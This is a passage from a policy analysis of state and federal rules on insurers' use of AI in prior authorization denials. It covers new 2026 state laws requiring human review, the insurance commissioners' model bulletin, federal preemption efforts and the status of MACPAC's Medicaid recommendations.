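States passed the seven laws in MACPAC's table under their power to regulate commercial health plans, although the table presents them as laws that affect Medicaid prior authorization. California's law has the clearest link to Medicaid. According to Proskauer's *This New Year California Imposes Guardrails on the Use of AI*, it applies to managed care plans in Medi-Cal, the state's Medicaid program, as long as this doesn't jeopardize federal funding. Indiana's law excludes fee-for-service Medicaid, and the state was still studying the effect on managed care when MACPAC published its chapter.

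In the other five states, the answer depends on how the statute defines the payers it covers. A company that holds a state insurance license and also runs a Medicaid plan could argue that the statute governs only its commercial business. The Medicaid agency can avoid that argument by copying the statute's requirements into its contract with the company. The agency's fee-for-service program would still need a separate rule, which Recommendation 2.2 would supply.

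### Laws passed in 2026

Seven more states passed laws in 2026 that restrict denials by AI. The laws' main terms appear in Silverboard, Barrera and Ryan (2026), in *States Continue Efforts to Regulate AI in Healthcare*, in National Law Review's *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend with New Laws* (2026), and in Manatt Health's *Health AI Policy Tracker* (2026).

| State | Effective | Who decides a medical denial | What the payer must disclose about AI |
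|---|---|---|---|
| Washington | June 11, 2026 | A licensed physician or other health professional | Share of denials that AI aided, to the state |
| Iowa | July 1, 2026 | A qualified reviewer or clinical peer | Nothing specific |
| Minnesota | August 25, 2026 | A person must review it | Its use, to enrollees and the state |
| Alabama | October 1, 2026 | A person must review it | Its use, to enrollees, with a yearly certification to the state |
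| Colorado | January 1, 2027 | A person must review it | Its use, to the state |
| Georgia | January 1, 2027 | A person, with a clinical peer taking part | Nothing specific |
| Utah | January 1, 2027 | A person using independent medical judgment | Its use, to the state and on the payer's website |

Counting the six earlier laws, at least 13 states now require a person to take part in denials or will require this from January. Published counts vary. RISE's *AI health insurance laws* (2026), for example, omits Minnesota but includes a new Illinois law on downcoding, in which an insurer pays for a cheaper service than the one the provider billed. Indiana also passed a downcoding law.

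Utah's wording is stronger than Recommendation 2.1's "review and authorize" because it requires the reviewer's judgment to be separate from the AI's recommendation. A state would still have to find out whether reviewers work that way. Planting errors in the AI's recommendations to see whether reviewers catch them would test this better than a signed statement.

Washington and Maryland will collect some of the data that MACPAC found missing. Washington's figure on AI-aided denials will be useful only if insurers count those denials the same way. Suppose an insurer uses software to sort all of its requests, and the software recommends denying 300 of the 1,000 requests that staff eventually deny. The insurer could report that AI aided 30% of its denials if it counts only those the software recommended, or 100% if it counts every denied request the software sorted.

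Maryland requires more detailed reports from insurers. Every quarter, they must report how many adverse decisions they made, for which types of service, and whether they used AI or other software. Silverboard and colleagues attribute this requirement to a 2026 law, although the AMA found the question about software in the 2025 law. The commissioner can also investigate an insurer whose denials rise significantly. For example, if an insurer's wheelchair denials doubled in the quarter it started using a new tool, the commissioner would know to review those denials.

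At least one of the new laws may cover Medicaid plans directly. Becker's Payer Issues' *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026* (2026) lists "managed care entities" among the organizations that Colorado's law covers. Washington's law covers health carriers, benefit managers and public employee plans, a list that doesn't include Medicaid by name.

### The insurance commissioners' bulletin

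Many states have acted without passing a statute. In 2023 the National Association of Insurance Commissioners adopted a model bulletin, a template that a state regulator can issue to insurers. According to KFF, at least 25 states had issued guidance based on it by early April 2026.

The bulletin covers all kinds of insurance. It says existing laws, including those against unfair practices and illegal discrimination, apply to decisions insurers make with AI. It also tells insurers to adopt written policies on AI and controls against harm. Regulators may ask how an insurer or its vendor developed and tested a system, such as software that screens wheelchair requests, and what results it produced. But the bulletin doesn't require a person to make each denial, so it can't replace Recommendation 2.1.

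The association is piloting an evaluation tool that helps regulators identify how insurers use AI, including in prior authorization, and where the AI is vulnerable. The tool could save Medicaid agencies some work. Insurance departments will collect the insurers' answers, but a Medicaid agency could arrange access to them or put the same questions in its contracts. Either option would fit Recommendation 2.4 and add little new reporting.

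### The federal push against state AI laws

The Trump administration sees many state AI laws as barriers to innovation. In 2025, congressional Republicans tried and failed to put a ten-year ban on state AI regulation into a budget law. That December, the president signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also told the Commerce Department to evaluate burdensome state laws by March 11, 2026. Manatt Health reported that Commerce had not published the evaluation as of July.

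An executive order can't override a state law by itself, as the National Health Law Program's *Federal AI Policy Threatens Prior Authorization Reform* points out. The Justice Department has to persuade a court that the law violates the Constitution or conflicts with a federal statute. By July it had tried this once, in Colorado. The AI company xAI sued on April 9, 2026 to block the state's 2024 law against algorithmic discrimination, and the Justice Department joined the case. The department argued that the law in effect made developers consider race and sex, in violation of the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. A federal court paused enforcement on April 27, and in May the state replaced the law with a much narrower one.

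That change removed some protection for patients. The original law would have covered insurers' decisions on care and given patients a right to appeal those made by AI. The replacement broadly exempts health plans and other organizations covered by HIPAA, the federal health privacy law. Colorado's separate law on prior authorization should fill part of the gap from January 2027.

The Justice Department's argument would be hard to use against a requirement that a clinician decide denials, because no one has to consider race or sex to comply with it. Provisions against discriminatory AI, such as those in California, Maryland and Washington, are closer to what the department challenged. The National Health Law Program warned that states might abandon protections for fear of being sued. Colorado did retreat on its general AI law, but seven states have passed prior authorization laws since the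 order.

The White House framework of March 20, 2026 goes further than the order by asking Congress to override "cumbersome" state AI laws. States would keep their general fraud and consumer protection laws. According to KFF, it is unclear which prior authorization protections would survive. Requirements for human review have a good chance, since states have long regulated how insurers decide claims. A state's power to inspect an algorithm looks more vulnerable, because an AI company could argue that inspection regulates the technology.

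On June 4, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would override state laws on the development of AI models. Iowa's and Utah's laws concern how an insurer uses a tool, so they would probably remain in force. A bill that also covered the use of AI could override them. ERISA, the federal law on employee benefits, is an example of a broad override. It exempts most private employers' self-insured plans from state insurance laws, and most workers with employer coverage are in such plans.

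Contract terms are safer from federal preemption than state statutes. Courts often treat a state that sets terms for services it buys as a customer instead of a regulator, so a federal ban on state regulation might not apply to those terms. Congress could still write a ban that covered contracts, and the argument that the state is acting as a customer would be weaker if it used its Medicaid contract to control a company's commercial business. A Medicaid clause on human review has further protection because it carries out a federal regulation. Guidance under Recommendation 2.1 would make that connection explicit, which may be its greatest value to states worried about preemption.

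As a purchaser of health coverage outside Medicaid, Connecticut announced rules in September 2026 on insurers' use of AI in its employee health plans, according to Golvala (2026), *CT announces AI regulations for state employee health plans*.

### Whether federal guidance would speed up adoption

MACPAC hopes that clearer rules would help useful automation spread as well as prevent wrong denials. It argues that payers hesitate to automate because they lack federal rules, and that guidance would remove their doubts and lead to faster decisions for patients.

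MACPAC's interviews support the claim that uncertainty about federal rules discourages the adoption of AI. Some interviewees feared bad publicity as well as the cost of rebuilding systems after a later federal rule. One plan contrasted the detailed federal guidance on data security with the lack of guidance on AI. But MACPAC also found automation in every state and plan it interviewed, and more than 50 health plans promised faster electronic decisions without waiting for guidance. The National Health Law Program cites a survey in which about three-quarters of individual and group plans used AI to approve requests, while 8% to 12% used it to support denials. These are mostly commercial plans, and three-quarters is about double the 37% that Mello and colleagues reported for prior authorization, so the two figures probably measure different things. Uncertainty may be slowing the more cautious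 Medicaid programs, but it hasn't stopped the industry from adopting AI and automation.

Guidance would remove only some of the doubt. It could confirm that software may approve an MRI by itself, but it wouldn't explain how plans should test that software. One vendor complained that there are no clear requirements for safety or testing. Guidance also wouldn't override stricter state laws. A company would still have to attest to its reviewers' qualifications in Iowa, post its use of AI online in Utah, and report AI-aided denials in Washington. Jones and Rogers expect guidance to reduce the variation between states. It would set the same minimum for every state, but companies would still face different requirements above it.

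Whether patients benefit depends on how plans use the permission. Automatic approvals pose little risk to patients, but there is limited evidence that approvals get faster, and cheaper review could lead plans to require prior authorization for more services.

State officials had mixed views on federal action. Several wanted CMS's help with oversight, but one objected to uniform rules. Another feared having to redo the system their state already had for overseeing AI. A managed care plan worried that regulation would block tools it needed to meet the new deadlines. One state official suggested a federal minimum that states could build on. MACPAC's recommendations mostly fit that suggestion because they set few new requirements.

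Commissioners Hill and Nardone also raised the concern that regulation moves more slowly than AI. CMS's main Medicare Advantage rule took about 13 months, long enough for several generations of models to appear. The delay would most harm technical standards, such as a required accuracy test for one type of model. A rule about who makes the decision would stay relevant longer, because it applies equally to flow charts and future models. It could still become outdated if software became more accurate than reviewers at judging requests. MACPAC's answer is regular reassessment, which is easier for guidance than for the regulation it wants in fee-for-service.

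### What has happened since June 2026

As of early December 2026, CMS does not appear to have issued the guidance that Recommendations 2.1 and 2.3 call for or proposed the regulation in 2.2. The two existing regulations still had their old wording in July and August. The proposed rule on drugs can't be a response to MACPAC, because CMS (2026) released it on April 10, four weeks before the commissioners voted.

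Six months is a short time for a federal agency to act on advice, and MACPAC set no deadline. The administration's wider policy gives some reason to expect delay. KFF reports that the administration did not finalize a 2024 proposal on bias in Medicare Advantage plans' use of AI. Another recent proposal would drop some requirements that health software developers disclose the data behind their AI. But guidance under Recommendation 2.1 would replace uncertainty with one national minimum, which fits the administration's complaint about a patchwork of state rules.

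Congress has paid more attention to WISeR, the test of AI-supported prior authorization in traditional Medicare. In June, the House Appropriations Committee voted to block it (Olsen, 2026, *House committee takes step toward blocking Medicare AI prior authorization pilot*). On July 16, the Senate voted along party lines to defeat a Democratic attempt to end the program (Olsen, 2026, *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*). Neither measure concerned Medicaid, so Medicaid plans could have continued as before even if WISeR had ended.

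The main interest groups had stated their views on AI in prior authorization before MACPAC published its report. The American Medical Association wants clinicians to review requests and payers to be more open about their use of AI, which fits both of MACPAC's aims. It has also strongly criticized WISeR. Many insurers pledged in 2025 that medical professionals would review denials involving clinical questions. Recommendation 2.1 would require this of their Medicaid plans, so insurers would find it awkward to oppose. They have more reason to resist detailed disclosure, which the pledge doesn't cover.

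Patients' advocates want to go further than MACPAC. The National Health Law Program argues that states should be free to protect consumers from AI, and its 2023 principles for automated systems call for due process in every decision about public benefits. That would include denials for administrative reasons, which MACPAC leaves to software. A provider representative also told MACPAC that different state rules could become hard for both providers and payers to follow.

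No state Medicaid agency appears to have announced a contract change in response to Recommendation 2.4. Such changes get little publicity, and a state may wait until it next renews its contracts, so some could be under way. If KFF repeats its 2025 survey of states, the results will show whether more states require plans to disclose their use of AI.
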